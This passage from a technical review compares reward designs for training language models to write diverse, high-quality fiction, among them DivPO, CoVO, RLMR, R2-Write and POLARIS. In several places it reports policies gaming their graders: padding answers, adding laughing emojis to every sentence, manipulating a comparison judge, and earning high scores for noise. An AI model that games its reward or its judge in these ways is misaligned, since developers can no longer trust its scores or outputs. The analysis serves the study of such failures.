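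One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote three stories about a new ruler's self-doubt and one about a newly promoted manager with the same problem. The Llama version wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. The Llama stories are more varied, but judging by its one-line summary, the diving story has little to do with the prompt.

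Five of the researchers also compared sets of stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's sets more diverse than GPT-4o's every time, and thought the new model had the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. Compared with ordinary DPO, the new model's sets were more diverse in 62% of cases and less diverse in 26%. They had the better story in 50% and the worse in 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the evaluators read summaries, because eight full stories would have been too much to compare at once. A summary can make a badly written story look coherent, so they could have missed the kind of noise that a reward for novelty risks producing.

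### Four measures in one weight

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, replaced the single deviation with a weighted sum:

$$a D + b N + c S + d Q$$

Here $D$ is diversity, $N$ novelty, $S$ surprise and $Q$ quality, each measured for the winning answer and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ set how much each counts. Setting $a$ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the method of Chung and colleagues.

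Surprise is an answer's perplexity under a large Gemma model, and quality is its score from an existing reward model. Novelty is based on how far apart the answer's words are in meaning, and is the absolute difference between that figure and the same figure for other answers to the prompt. An answer therefore counts as novel if its vocabulary is unusually scattered or unusually narrow, so a story that used only words for kinds of fish could score well on novelty.

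In this method, the sum only sets how much the policy learns from each pair, after people have chosen the winner. If the sum were itself the reward, noisy text could earn a high reward. The pairs come from MuCE, a collection of more than 200,000 human answers to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, with at least two raters per answer. The researchers used 42,058 English pairs for preference training.

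The researchers report that versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B trained this way gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o, while keeping quality high, in both automated and human evaluations. Many of the tests involve tasks such as finding unusual uses for an object or solving an everyday problem, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can write a good long story. The additional tests on NoveltyBench, a public benchmark, provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because NoveltyBench measures quality with a Skywork reward model built on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, which appears to be the grader that the researchers used for their quality weight. The novelty measure compares each answer only with other people's answers to the same question, so a famous metaphor would count as novel if nobody else in the test had used it.

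### Rare and good against common and bad

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps DPO's loss but changes how training pairs are chosen. The policy writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO takes a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, then pairs the most unusual answer in the first with the most common answer in the second.

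The setting ρ controls the size of the groups. Suppose the scores of ten bear stories run from 0 to 1 and ρ is 30%. Any story scoring at least 0.7 can be the winner, and any scoring at most 0.3 can be the loser. If the high-scoring group contains two lighthouse stories and one in which the bear walks home backwards, the backwards story wins. In the low-scoring group, a clumsy lighthouse story loses even if a page of gibberish scores lower.

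DivPO therefore does not choose gibberish as the losing example when a more ordinary bad story is available, so it does not directly train the policy to avoid gibberish. If the grader overrates the gibberish enough to put it in the high-scoring group, DivPO is likely to choose it as the winner. The threshold rule has the same weakness in the example of the three endings.

The first experiment asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. The researchers measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of correctly formatted answers. Average diversity was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO on fresh samples and 54.1% after DivPO on fresh samples. The paper's abstract reports DivPO's improvement over DPO as 45.6%, but that is the difference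 in percentage points, and DivPO's average is more than six times DPO's.

The abstract also claims a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO. That figure comes from a task in which the model lists five words that could be used in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the average reward model score was 6.4% lower than DPO's. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO lists contained 58 different words, including "maelstrom", "aesthete" and "ennui", and had the same average score.

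When the researchers turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, the gain was much smaller. The untrained Llama wrote every story, using keywords from each model. Stories from DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, and about 6% more than those from the untrained model's. All the quality scores came from one reward model, so the study cannot show whether readers would find the more varied stories as good.

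Chung and colleagues compared DivPO with their own method on Reddit stories, with up to 12 per prompt. DivPO usually scored slightly higher for quality and lower for diversity. Both methods mainly improve diversity, because they define how unusual an answer is relative to other answers or to the policy's own probabilities.

### Counting the repeats during training

A policy trained on a fixed set of pairs can start repeating a new story that the weights do not cover. Reinforcement learning can instead measure diversity in every new batch and reduce the reward for a story as the policy repeats it.

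DARLING, which Tianjian Li and colleagues described in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how many others in its group differ from it. A trained classifier determines whether two answers have essentially the same content. Suppose a group of eight stories contains five about lighthouses, each with a quality score of 0.8, and three that are unrelated to them or to each other, each with a score of 0.7. Each lighthouse story differs from three of the other seven, so its reward is 0.8 × 3/7, or about 0.34. Each unrelated story differs from all seven, so its reward is 0.7. If the policy later writes one of those three stories most of the time, that story's reward falls in the same way.

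Li and colleagues report that models trained with this reward gave better and more varied answers in instruction following and creative writing than models trained on quality alone. The classifier improves on counting words because retelling the lighthouse story in different words doesn't increase the reward. However, it doesn't filter out noise, so the reward relies entirely on the quality score for that.

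Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, measure diversity for a whole group at once. Their method, DQO, builds a table of how similar each answer is to every other and calculates its determinant. In the simplest case, with two answers of similarity $s$, the determinant is

$$\begin{vmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{vmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

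For two answers, the determinant is 1 if they are completely dissimilar and 0 if they are identical. In a larger group, a single exact repeat makes the determinant zero, whereas it would not make the average distance between pairs zero.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward diversity only in stories that meet a quality threshold. An LLM judge and some automatic checks test whether a story follows the prompt, reaches an ending, and avoids comments outside the story. A story that meets at least two of these three criteria can earn a diversity reward on top of its quality score. A story with a critical flaw, such as incoherence, gets −1.

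The diversity reward covers features that readers would recognise. The judge assigns each story one of nine genres, three styles and three tones, and the policy gets a higher reward when its ten stories for a prompt are spread evenly over them. Another part of the reward discourages repeated names. If a story has two names, one found in none of the other nine stories and one found in three of them, the average overlap is 1/6 and the reward for names is (1 − 1/6)⁵, or about 0.40. If a story's only name was Elias and the other nine also had an Elias, its reward for names would be 0.

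The researchers compared their method, DivLM, with DQO and with the deviation-weighted DPO of Chung and colleagues, retraining Llama 3.1 8B with each. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts:

| | Original Llama | DQO | Deviation-weighted DPO | DivLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated quality checks (0 to 1) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Genres, tones and styles covered (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
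| Embedding distance (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Quality, rated by people (1 to 5) | not rated | 4.01 | 1.79 | 4.02 |
| Diversity, rated by people (1 to 5) | not rated | 2.82 | 2.95 | 3.87 |

The result for deviation-weighted DPO differs greatly from the original paper's. Fewer than 2% of the model's stories reached an ending, and about 60% contained comments outside the story. The original evaluation used summaries, which could have hidden both faults. But a model trained on Reddit posts may have learned to address its readers, which the new tests explicitly penalise. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also used their own data and were testing a rival to their own method, so an independent comparison would help show how much the weighting contributes to these faults.

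The table also shows that embedding distance is a weak measure of diversity. Deviation-weighted DPO had the largest distance of the four, but people rated its diversity barely above DQO's. The researchers suggest that readers give little credit for variety among bad stories. In another test, replacing DivLM's diversity reward with embedding distance hardly changed the distance, but the stories covered far fewer combinations of tone and style.

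DivLM's quality checks set a low standard, since a dull story with an ending can pass all of them. Human ratings suggest that its stories were at least readable, but the method doesn't reward one competent story over another. Its gains are also limited to diversity. A comic romance and a sombre mystery fall into different categories even if both are full of clichés, and the researchers acknowledge that diversity is only one part of creativity.

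### A score without a separate grader

CoVO, short for "context-based score for value and originality", takes both measures from a language model's probabilities. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, define it for a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ as

$$\lambda_v \log p(x \mid y) \;-\; \lambda_o \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term measures value by how easily the model could guess the prompt from the text. A story in which a bear leaves a seal on the beach makes its prompt easy to guess, while instructions for descaling a kettle, written in response to the same prompt, would not. The second term measures originality by the text's surprisal given the prompt. The researchers set both λs to 1.

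With equal weights, the two terms do not balance in the way one might expect. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(y \mid x) = \log p(x) - \log p(y)$$

Because the prompt is fixed, log p(x) is the same for every text, so the ranking depends only on −log p(y). This is the text's surprisal without any prompt, and random words maximise it. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention this interpretation.

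In practice, each term is averaged over its own number of tokens, so the equation no longer holds exactly. Even with this averaging, random text can score well above a typical poem. Llama 3 8B's poems had an average value of −5.35 and originality of 1.65, a total of −3.7. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so random tokens would have an originality of at least ln 128,000, or 11.8. Even if the model then guessed the prompt by picking tokens at random, the value would be −11.8 and the total would be about 0.

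The researchers reduce the imbalance by measuring each token's probability relative to the most probable token at that point. When they left out this step, the poems became more ungrammatical and repetitive. A KL penalty also helps, as does starting with a policy that seldom writes pure gibberish. Without the penalty, one policy sometimes listed words associated with the requested tone. It once wrote only "a poem", which makes the prompt easy to guess, and got one of the highest scores.

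The poetry experiment is unusual in testing originality against existing writing. The researchers searched about 84,000 public-domain poems for the longest run of tokens that each generated poem shared with them. Before CoVO training, Llama reproduced Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow" almost in full, and its longest match was 149 tokens. After training, the longest match on the same kinds of prompt was 8 tokens, or 16 with the KL penalty. This is evidence of less copying, although a poem can avoid copying and still be stale. Training also reduced the share of poems that met the line requirements of their form from 36% to 8%, or to 30% with the penalty.

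On NoveltyBench, which asks for ten answers to each prompt, CoVO raised the number of distinct answers from a small Llama model from 4.3 to 8.7. The quality score stayed at 3.9, which the researchers describe as no significant change. But that score adds up the quality of the distinct answers and gives no credit for repeats, so the average distinct answer must have been considerably worse when twice as many produced the same total. With the KL penalty, the model gave 7.1 distinct answers and the total rose to 4.9, a better trade-off. The study did not include human evaluation of quality or originality.

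Lange tested CoVO on humour by adding its score to that of a Bradley-Terry grader trained on ratings of captions from the *New Yorker*'s cartoon contest. He first trained a Qwen3 model to imitate good human captions, then used GRPO with several weightings of the two scores. The resulting policies either were no funnier than the imitation model or collapsed into degenerate text, and PPO and DPO did no better. In 920 ranking judgements, people strongly preferred human captions and did not rate the GRPO model's captions above the imitation model's.

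According to Lange, this happened because both rewards detected an incongruity but not whether the caption resolved it. In one contest, people preferred "Pachydermatologists" to "I prefer it to the spray", but the grader ranked the second higher. The first is funny only to someone who realises that it casts the hunters in the cartoon as skin parasites. CoVO cannot detect whether a caption resolves the incongruity either. A caption that mentions the right objects and is improbable under the model will score well on both terms, even if it doesn't make sense as a joke.

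### Keeping many winners

Another way to avoid a single favourite, used in evolutionary computing, is to keep a collection of unlike solutions. *Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed from 2008, scores a candidate by its average distance from its nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. Quality does not affect the score. In a maze where heading straight for the exit leads into dead ends, robots rewarded for ending up somewhere new found the exit far more reliably than robots rewarded for getting close to it.

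Searching for novelty suits a maze because the walls limit where a robot can go, so the search eventually runs out of useless places. Text has no similar limit, so a search for new strings of words could keep collecting gibberish forever.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, puts quality back. The developer chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. For poems, the rows could be five forms and the columns five tones, making 25 cells. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

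1. Pick a poem from an occupied cell and write a variation of it.
2. Work out which cell the variation belongs in, such as "dark limerick".
3. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it is better than the poem already there.

A dark limerick competes only with other dark limericks, so a slightly better happy sonnet cannot displace it. Random words may land in an empty cell at first, but because the grid is fixed, they cannot keep earning credit for being new. Any better poem of the same type replaces them.

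Writing variations and judging them used to require a custom program for each task. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, or QDAIF, by Herbie Bradley and colleagues (2023), uses language models for both. One model writes new texts from examples in the archive, and a model also judges their quality and assigns each one to a cell. In tests on opinion pieces, stories and poems, QDAIF filled more of the grid with good texts than methods without an archive, and people agreed reasonably well with the model's evaluations.

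QDAIF improves diversity along the features the developer has chosen. Two dark limericks with completely different ideas still compete for the same cell, and the one the judge rates higher wins. A nonsensical poem that the judge overrates can also hold its cell for the rest of the search. QDAIF doesn't compare poems with existing writing, so a limerick memorized from the training data could win its cell. The search also leaves the model unchanged, so a developer who wanted a more varied policy would have to train the model on the archive afterwards.

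### Is the trade-off forced?

In the first example, the polished ending has the highest quality, the noise has the highest novelty, and the original ending falls between them on both. If the policy can do no better, these three endings lie on a *frontier*, where raising one measure lowers the other. The practical question is whether training can move the frontier or only choose a point on it.

Vishakh Padmakumar, who also worked on deviation weighting, and colleagues addressed this in *Beyond Memorization* (2025). They defined originality as the share of a text's word sequences that never occur in the model's training data, and combined it with a quality score through the harmonic mean:

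$$\frac{2 \times \text{originality} \times \text{quality}}{\text{originality} + \text{quality}}$$

This punishes a low value on either side. It would give the polished ending 0.32, the original one 0.65 and the noise 0.18.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested OLMo and Pythia models, whose training data is public, on story completion, poetry and creative tool use. The models' writing scored lower than people's. Changing the prompts or the sampling raised originality but lowered quality, which moved a model along its frontier between the two. Larger models and post-training shifted the frontier, giving more of one measure for the same amount of the other. This is consistent with the finding that preference training narrows a model's output, because the study compared each text with the training data and not with the model's other texts. A model can therefore score well even if it gives many users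 the same original, competent poem.

Other evidence suggests that the trade-off depends on the writer's ability. Saakyan and colleagues found that more novel phrases were less likely to make sense in the models' passages, but not in the professionals' *New Yorker* fiction. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that professional prose is less predictable than models' prose, that the gap widens after post-training, and that less predictable writing tends to be slightly better. Tutone and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, but their human stories came from Reddit. A skilled writer may be able to use surprises that would make an amateur's or a model's writing incoherent.

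Franceschelli and Musolesi cite a 2019 proof by Lav Varshney of a mathematical limit on combining Bayesian surprise with quality. Such a limit would rule out a text that is best on both measures, but it does not mean that today's models are close to it.

Several of the training methods have a setting that trades quality against variety. Raising DivPO's ρ gives more variety and lower quality scores, and adding a KL penalty to CoVO usually does the reverse. Lanchantin and colleagues also claim that DivPO improves the trade-off itself, because at any given quality score its keyword lists were more varied than those they could get by changing the temperature or DPO's β.

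DivLM's results depended heavily on the starting model. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos first trained Llama's base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then added back 60% of the difference between the base model's weights and those of its instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning from there raised the average diversity reward to 87% above the original tuned model's, compared with 18% when the same reinforcement learning was applied directly to the tuned model. A policy can be rewarded only for stories that it sometimes writes, and the fiction training seems to have widened the range of stories the model writes. When they added back 40% of the difference or less, the policy could not stay above the quality threshold long enough to learn diversity, and when they added back all of it, the policy had too little freedom to change.

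*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) also draws on the base model's variety. The researchers train a model to insert passages that read more like a base model's writing, while the rest keeps the quality of a post-trained model's. Annotators rated this model's stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases, and the researchers report no loss of quality.

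These human judgements are better evidence than a frontier drawn from automated scores, because in those scores a policy that exploits its grader looks the same as one that has moved the frontier. If the grader gives noise 0.5 for quality, the noise's score on Padmakumar's harmonic mean rises to 0.67, which ranks it just above the original ending at 0.65.

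## Which reward designs for fiction resist exploitation?

The rules in the previous section for combining novelty and quality all pass the grader's mistakes on to the reward. Other designs try to make those mistakes rarer, or to reduce what a policy can gain from them, by using a second checker, written reasons, comparisons, human examples or explicit rules.

### A second grader with a veto

Policies trained on a writing grader alone often learn to write longer answers. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way at Tencent. Its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, while it became worse at following instructions. The researchers then added a second model that passes or fails each answer on the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a word limit.

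A fixed deduction for failing may be too small to matter. Suppose the grader gives three bear stories 8, 8 and 3 for quality, and the second story breaks the word limit. Deducting one point leaves it at 7, above the new group mean of 6, so GRPO still makes it more probable. RLMR instead calculates a deduction for each group that leaves every failing story at least γ points below the mean. If $k$ of $n$ stories fail, and the best of those has a quality score of $r_{\max}$, the smallest such deduction is

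$$\delta = \frac{n\,(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

With γ = 1, this comes to (27 − 19)/2, or 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, and only the first story gains probability.

This rule can also reinforce bad writing. If both good stories break the limit, the deduction is 8, the scores become 0, 0 and 3, and the policy learns to write more like the dull story. The rule would reinforce a page of noise of the right length in the same way. RLMR discards groups in which every story fails the check or every story scores badly, but it keeps groups like this one.

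RLMR treats a partly compliant answer as a complete failure, although the paper's own case study suggests that readers may not. In that study, a doctor's reply to a patient's letter had to include two prescribed sentences. A warm reply that left one out got 3 points, and a formulaic reply with both got 2. If the grader gave the same scores and the group contained only these two replies, RLMR would reinforce the formulaic one.

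Liao and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-32B, using Claude 4 Sonnet to judge quality:

| Reward | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing grader only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Checker only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR without the full group filter | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

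The veto seems to explain the improvement in following instructions. Most of the gain in writing quality over simple averaging came with the filter, which removes groups that provide little training signal for the policy.

People also compared answers to 200 prompts, preferring RLMR to the writing-only policy in 45.5% of cases and to the averaging policy in 33.5%. Those figures mean little without the shares of ties and losses, which the paper gives only in a chart. The 72.75% win rate claimed in the abstract matches neither figure. A checker of this kind can stop a policy from padding its stories, but not from using lighthouses or empty metaphors unless the prompt forbids them.

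### Verdicts with reasons

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a generative reward model that analyses two continuations of a story before choosing one. They began with more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. They kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and trained the reward model to imitate those analyses.

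The grader was then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, along with others on which several LLM judges agreed unanimously. It got +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, whether or not its written analysis gave the real reason. This goes beyond the LitBench experiment, in which imitating GPT-4.1's explanations made a grader less accurate, because this grader was also trained on reasoning it generated itself.

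On 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters, the grader's accuracy rose from 63.1% after imitation to 68.3% after practice. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 62.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%. Practice also raised the accuracy of two smaller versions of the grader, by 6.3 and 4.9 points. A Bradley-Terry grader of the same size scored 54.1%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on 500 pairs. Bradley-Terry graders did as well as generative ones on LitBench, so this one's low score may be due to how the researchers trained it.

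The researchers used the grader to train a 72-billion-parameter policy and tested it on 300 new prompts. Human readers preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of cases and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%. They also preferred its stories to those of a policy trained the same way with the Bradley-Terry grader 62.7% of the time. This second comparison is good evidence that the choice of grader affected the stories, although the researchers do not state whether the readers were blinded. Each prompt supplied an outline, character profiles and the earlier plot, which left little room for an original story idea. The researchers collected creativity ratings on a scale from 1 to 12 but did not report them.

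Their method also contains what amounts to a novelty bonus. It changes the reward according to the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about its next words as it wrote:

| | Grader prefers the story | Grader prefers the other story |
|---|---|---|
| Above-median entropy | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Below-median entropy | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The researchers intended these weights to focus training on confident mistakes and uncertain successes. But they also give a high-entropy story that wins 28% of its comparisons the same average reward as a low-entropy story that wins 60%. A policy could therefore earn more reward by writing less predictably, even if the writing were worse. Readers preferred the policy trained with these weights to one trained without them 58.9% of the time, so the weights did no obvious harm in this run.

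### Better than what?

Comparing stories limits the damage from exaggerated scores, because a narrow win and a wide one earn the same reward. *Writing-Zero* (2025), by Ruipeng Jia and colleagues, introduced the version of this method that Li and colleagues used to train their policy. The algorithm picks one story in each group at random, and the grader compares the others with it. A story gets +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. In an earlier example, a Bradley-Terry grader gave a story 4.1 extra points for ten unnecessary metaphors, but here those metaphors could at most win the story its comparison, for a reward of +1.

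When a grader compares a policy's stories with each other, the standard shifts as the policy changes. If the grader favors metaphors, a story with eleven beats a story with ten, and once every story has eleven, a story with twelve wins. The comparison never sets a limit. Jia and colleagues reported that their method resisted reward hacking better than numerical scores did. But in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, a policy trained on comparisons learned to manipulate its judge.

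*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare each answer with a fixed, high-quality reference. The answer scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Once a story reliably beats the reference, adding more metaphors doesn't raise its reward. But a policy that always beats the reference has nothing left to learn from it, so developers would have to supply better references as training continues.

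*R2-Write* includes a direct test of comparisons against numerical marks. Starting from a Qwen3-8B model that scored 71.8 on WritingBench, the researchers trained four versions:

| Training algorithm | Numerical marks | Comparison with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 77.9 |

Comparison did better with both algorithms, though an LLM judge also supplied these scores.

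The main aim of R2-Write is to teach a model to criticise and revise its draft while reasoning. A second reward, $R_p$, therefore covers the self-criticism. Each criticism gets +1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a suitable change and leads to that change in the final text. Otherwise it gets −1. $R_p$ is the average, and $R_a$ is the reward for the answer itself:

$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0 \\ R_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

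The condition stops a policy from earning reward for impressive self-criticism attached to a losing story. The weight α still matters, as these totals for α = 0.5 show:

| Story against the reference | All criticisms sound | Half sound | None sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Ties | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Loses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A tie with excellent self-criticism gets a higher reward than a win with mixed self-criticism, and a tie with poor self-criticism gets a lower reward than a loss. Setting α above two-thirds removes both anomalies.

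Adding the second reward raised the trained model's WritingBench score from 82.2 to 83.8 and shortened its reasoning by about 20%. Its score for self-criticism quality rose from 0.66 to 0.81, but that test used the same three criteria as the reward. The researchers designed the method to correct faults such as contradictions and missed requirements, which they distinguish from matters of taste. It could make an original story more coherent, but it doesn't specifically reward originality.

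### A human story in every group

GRPO can only choose among the stories that the policy writes. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, add a human one. They took 1,388 stories from published anthologies and had a language model infer a prompt for each. During training, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model writes five stories for a prompt, and the original joins them as a sixth. Gemini 3 Flash scores all six. The human story's advantage is

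$$A^* = \alpha_t\,\frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r^*$ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's five rewards. The weight $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps.

Suppose the policy's stories earn 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48, and the human story earns 0.65. The policy's best story has an advantage of +1.41. The human story has an advantage of +2.97 with the weight, and would have +7.42 without it. The human example therefore has the most influence when the policy's own stories are hard to tell apart, which is when GRPO would otherwise magnify tiny differences.

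This defence depends on the judge scoring good human writing highly. If the judge gave the human story only 0.40, its advantage would be −0.57, and the policy would learn to write *less* like it. Several judges in earlier sections scored machine prose above human prose, a bias that StoryReward's training was meant to remove. In POLARIS, the human stories usually scored well above the policy's, so the anchor probably pushed the policy towards human writing. That could change as the policy's scores improve.

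A human anchor also creates a risk of copying. Given the reasoning text used in training and the opening of a human story, the trained model reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6% to 7% of tests. Given only the prompt, it produced 500 outputs, none of which shared a run of 20 tokens with the original story. The model had therefore memorised some of the stories, but ordinary users who supply only a prompt are unlikely to get copied passages.

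Using human stories as an anchor had a modest measured benefit. On the researchers' quality scale, the starting model scored 18.5, GRPO without human stories scored 49.7, and GRPO with them scored 52.1. For stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, GRPO scored 37.7 without human stories and 44.1 with them. GPT-5.4 gave all these scores, the researchers ran each version only once, and readers did not compare the two. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from the detailed rubric that both versions used in their reward.

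### Writing the rules down

The POLARIS rubric awards up to 100 points for six strengths, including character, voice and narrative arc. It deducts up to 151 for ten faults, including generic language, over-explanation, and predictability and cliché. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the list leaves out. Each item has its own maximum, so a policy that learns to write ornate prose because the judge scores it highly can gain only a limited number of points for voice.

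Rubrics are also easy to repair. Rajendhran and colleagues noticed that policies trained on their rubric's positive items wrote purple prose, so they added a deduction for overwrought language. They also found that very short stories scored too well because the judge had fewer sentences to fault. To correct this, they multiply the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to its target length, so a story a quarter as long as requested keeps half its reward. They divide the rubric score by its maximum before capping the total at 2 in either direction, so the cap mainly limits penalties.

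The repairs only partly worked. The writing generally improved during training, but overwrought prose was a partial exception, and human readers still complained about it. One reader thought many of the puns and technical references in a story set in Osaka "fall flat and feel too 'try hard'". Readers also found contradictory details in stories whose voice they liked.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used rubrics on a much larger scale to train Kimi K2 in 2025. According to its technical report, the model judges its own answers by criteria such as clarity and engagement, and by rules against known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user. Moonshot acknowledges in the report that this may favour confident, assertive answers even when a question is ambiguous. In fiction, that could penalise an evasive narrator or an unresolved ending.

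In 2026, a programmer tried the same approach on jokes, using Kimi K2 as the policy. The programmer split "funny" into seven more specific criteria, such as whether a joke uses real names and whether it develops a single premise. After a few hundred steps, the policy was adding a laughing emoji to every sentence because this raised the smaller judge's scores. The programmer then added an eighth rule that gave zero to any joke with a laugh signal, hedging, commentary on itself or stock AI phrasing. The sample jokes that followed are mostly specific and free of emojis, but the programmer published no test with readers.

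The main objection to rubrics is that good writing often breaks rules. The rule against hedging, for example, would give a score of zero to a comic character who qualifies every sentence. In The Atlantic's *The Human Skill That Eludes AI* (March 2026), a former rater for an AI lab described a similar problem with a cap on exclamation marks, which took priority over the quality of the text. A story told by an excited child might need twenty exclamation marks, but under RLMR, a checker enforcing the cap would always give it a negative advantage, however good it was.

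Better wording can improve a rubric item, but it also brings back the judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace, along with the judge's biases. For example, a judge applying "exclamation marks serve the narrator's voice" instead of "no more than three exclamation marks" has to decide what serves the voice. Making a rule more flexible spares the exceptions that a strict rule would penalise, but also makes it easier to exploit. A developer could therefore reserve strict rules for tricks with almost no literary use, such as notes to the judge praising the story, and apply only small deductions for everything else. The 8-point bonus in POLARIS also allows for virtues that nobody listed, although a single serious deduction can outweigh it.

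### Who marks the stories?

LLM judges supply both the training signal and much of the evidence for these designs. If the training and evaluation judges share a preference, a policy that exploits it will appear to have improved, even if the judges are models from different companies.

EQ-Bench, a common test of this kind created by Samuel Paech, began as a test of emotional intelligence and now includes creative-writing tasks that LLM judges score or compare. Rajendhran and colleagues report that POLARIS ranked third of 14 models on EQ-Bench Creative, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash judged that ranking and had also supplied the rewards during training. When GPT-5.4 scored the same 14 models, POLARIS came seventh. The difference may partly reflect the switch from comparisons to scores, but a policy trained on Gemini 3 Flash's rewards would be expected to do best when Gemini 3 Flash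 is the judge.

Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS, so self-preference does not explain the result. But the policy may still have learned to match the judge's preferences more closely than the judge's own stories do.

They also ran a blinded test with two human readers, which allows a rough comparison. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which convert into expected win rates:

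| Opponent | POLARIS's expected win rate according to Gemini 3 Flash | POLARIS's win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Its starting model (9 billion parameters) | 86% | 67.5% |
| A larger Qwen model (27 billion parameters) | 71% | 51.2% |

The readers confirmed that training had improved the model, but by much less than the training judge's ratings implied. The readers' prompts differed slightly from the judge's, since some came from another benchmark and asked for nonfiction. The sample was also small, with 60 prompt-and-text pairs and percentages consistent with only 40 judgements per opponent. Even so, the judge's figures fall outside the 95% confidence intervals for the readers' results (55% to 80% and 41% to 61%).

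Scoring criteria can overlap too. EQ-Bench's test of long stories and the POLARIS rubric both deduct marks for purple prose and uncreative writing. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat improvement on the EQ-Bench test as limited evidence that the gains carry over.

The four projects provide this much evidence from readers:

| | Human test | Blinded? | Was originality measured? |
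|---|---|---|---|
| RLMR | 200 prompts | not stated | only as part of the description of the top quality mark |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | 300 prompts | not stated | creativity ratings collected but not reported |
| R2-Write | none in the main results | – | no |
| POLARIS | 60 prompt-and-text pairs, two readers | yes | cliché score from an LLM judge |

POLARIS's improvement in writing over the model it started from is the only result here known to have held up in blinded reading. Deviation-weighted DPO also did well in a blinded comparison, but only of summaries. None of the four projects reports human ratings of originality, so their gains could come entirely from better-made conventional stories.

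### Several judges

If one judge can be fooled, a developer might average the scores of several, which works well when their mistakes are independent. In the earlier example with 100 strange and 100 conventional stories, the top strange story outscored the top conventional one by 3.6 to 2.8. Averaging four judges with independent errors would halve the error. The top strange story would then score about 1.5 and the top conventional one about 2.6, so the developer would usually keep the conventional story, which is better.

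Real judges share some of their mistakes. If half of the error variance in the example were common to all four judges, the two stories would tie at 2.7. Adding more judges would help only slightly, because averaging can't remove an error they all make. *Helping or Herding?* (Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) tested groups of reward models on tasks such as summarisation and found that the groups reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar errors.

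Rajendhran and colleagues had three judges score 100 human stories and 100 by GPT-5.4, using an earlier version of their rubric and EQ-Bench's criteria for long stories:

| Judge | Earlier POLARIS rubric: human / GPT-5.4 | EQ-Bench criteria: human / GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 / 93.4 | 81.1 / 74.9 |
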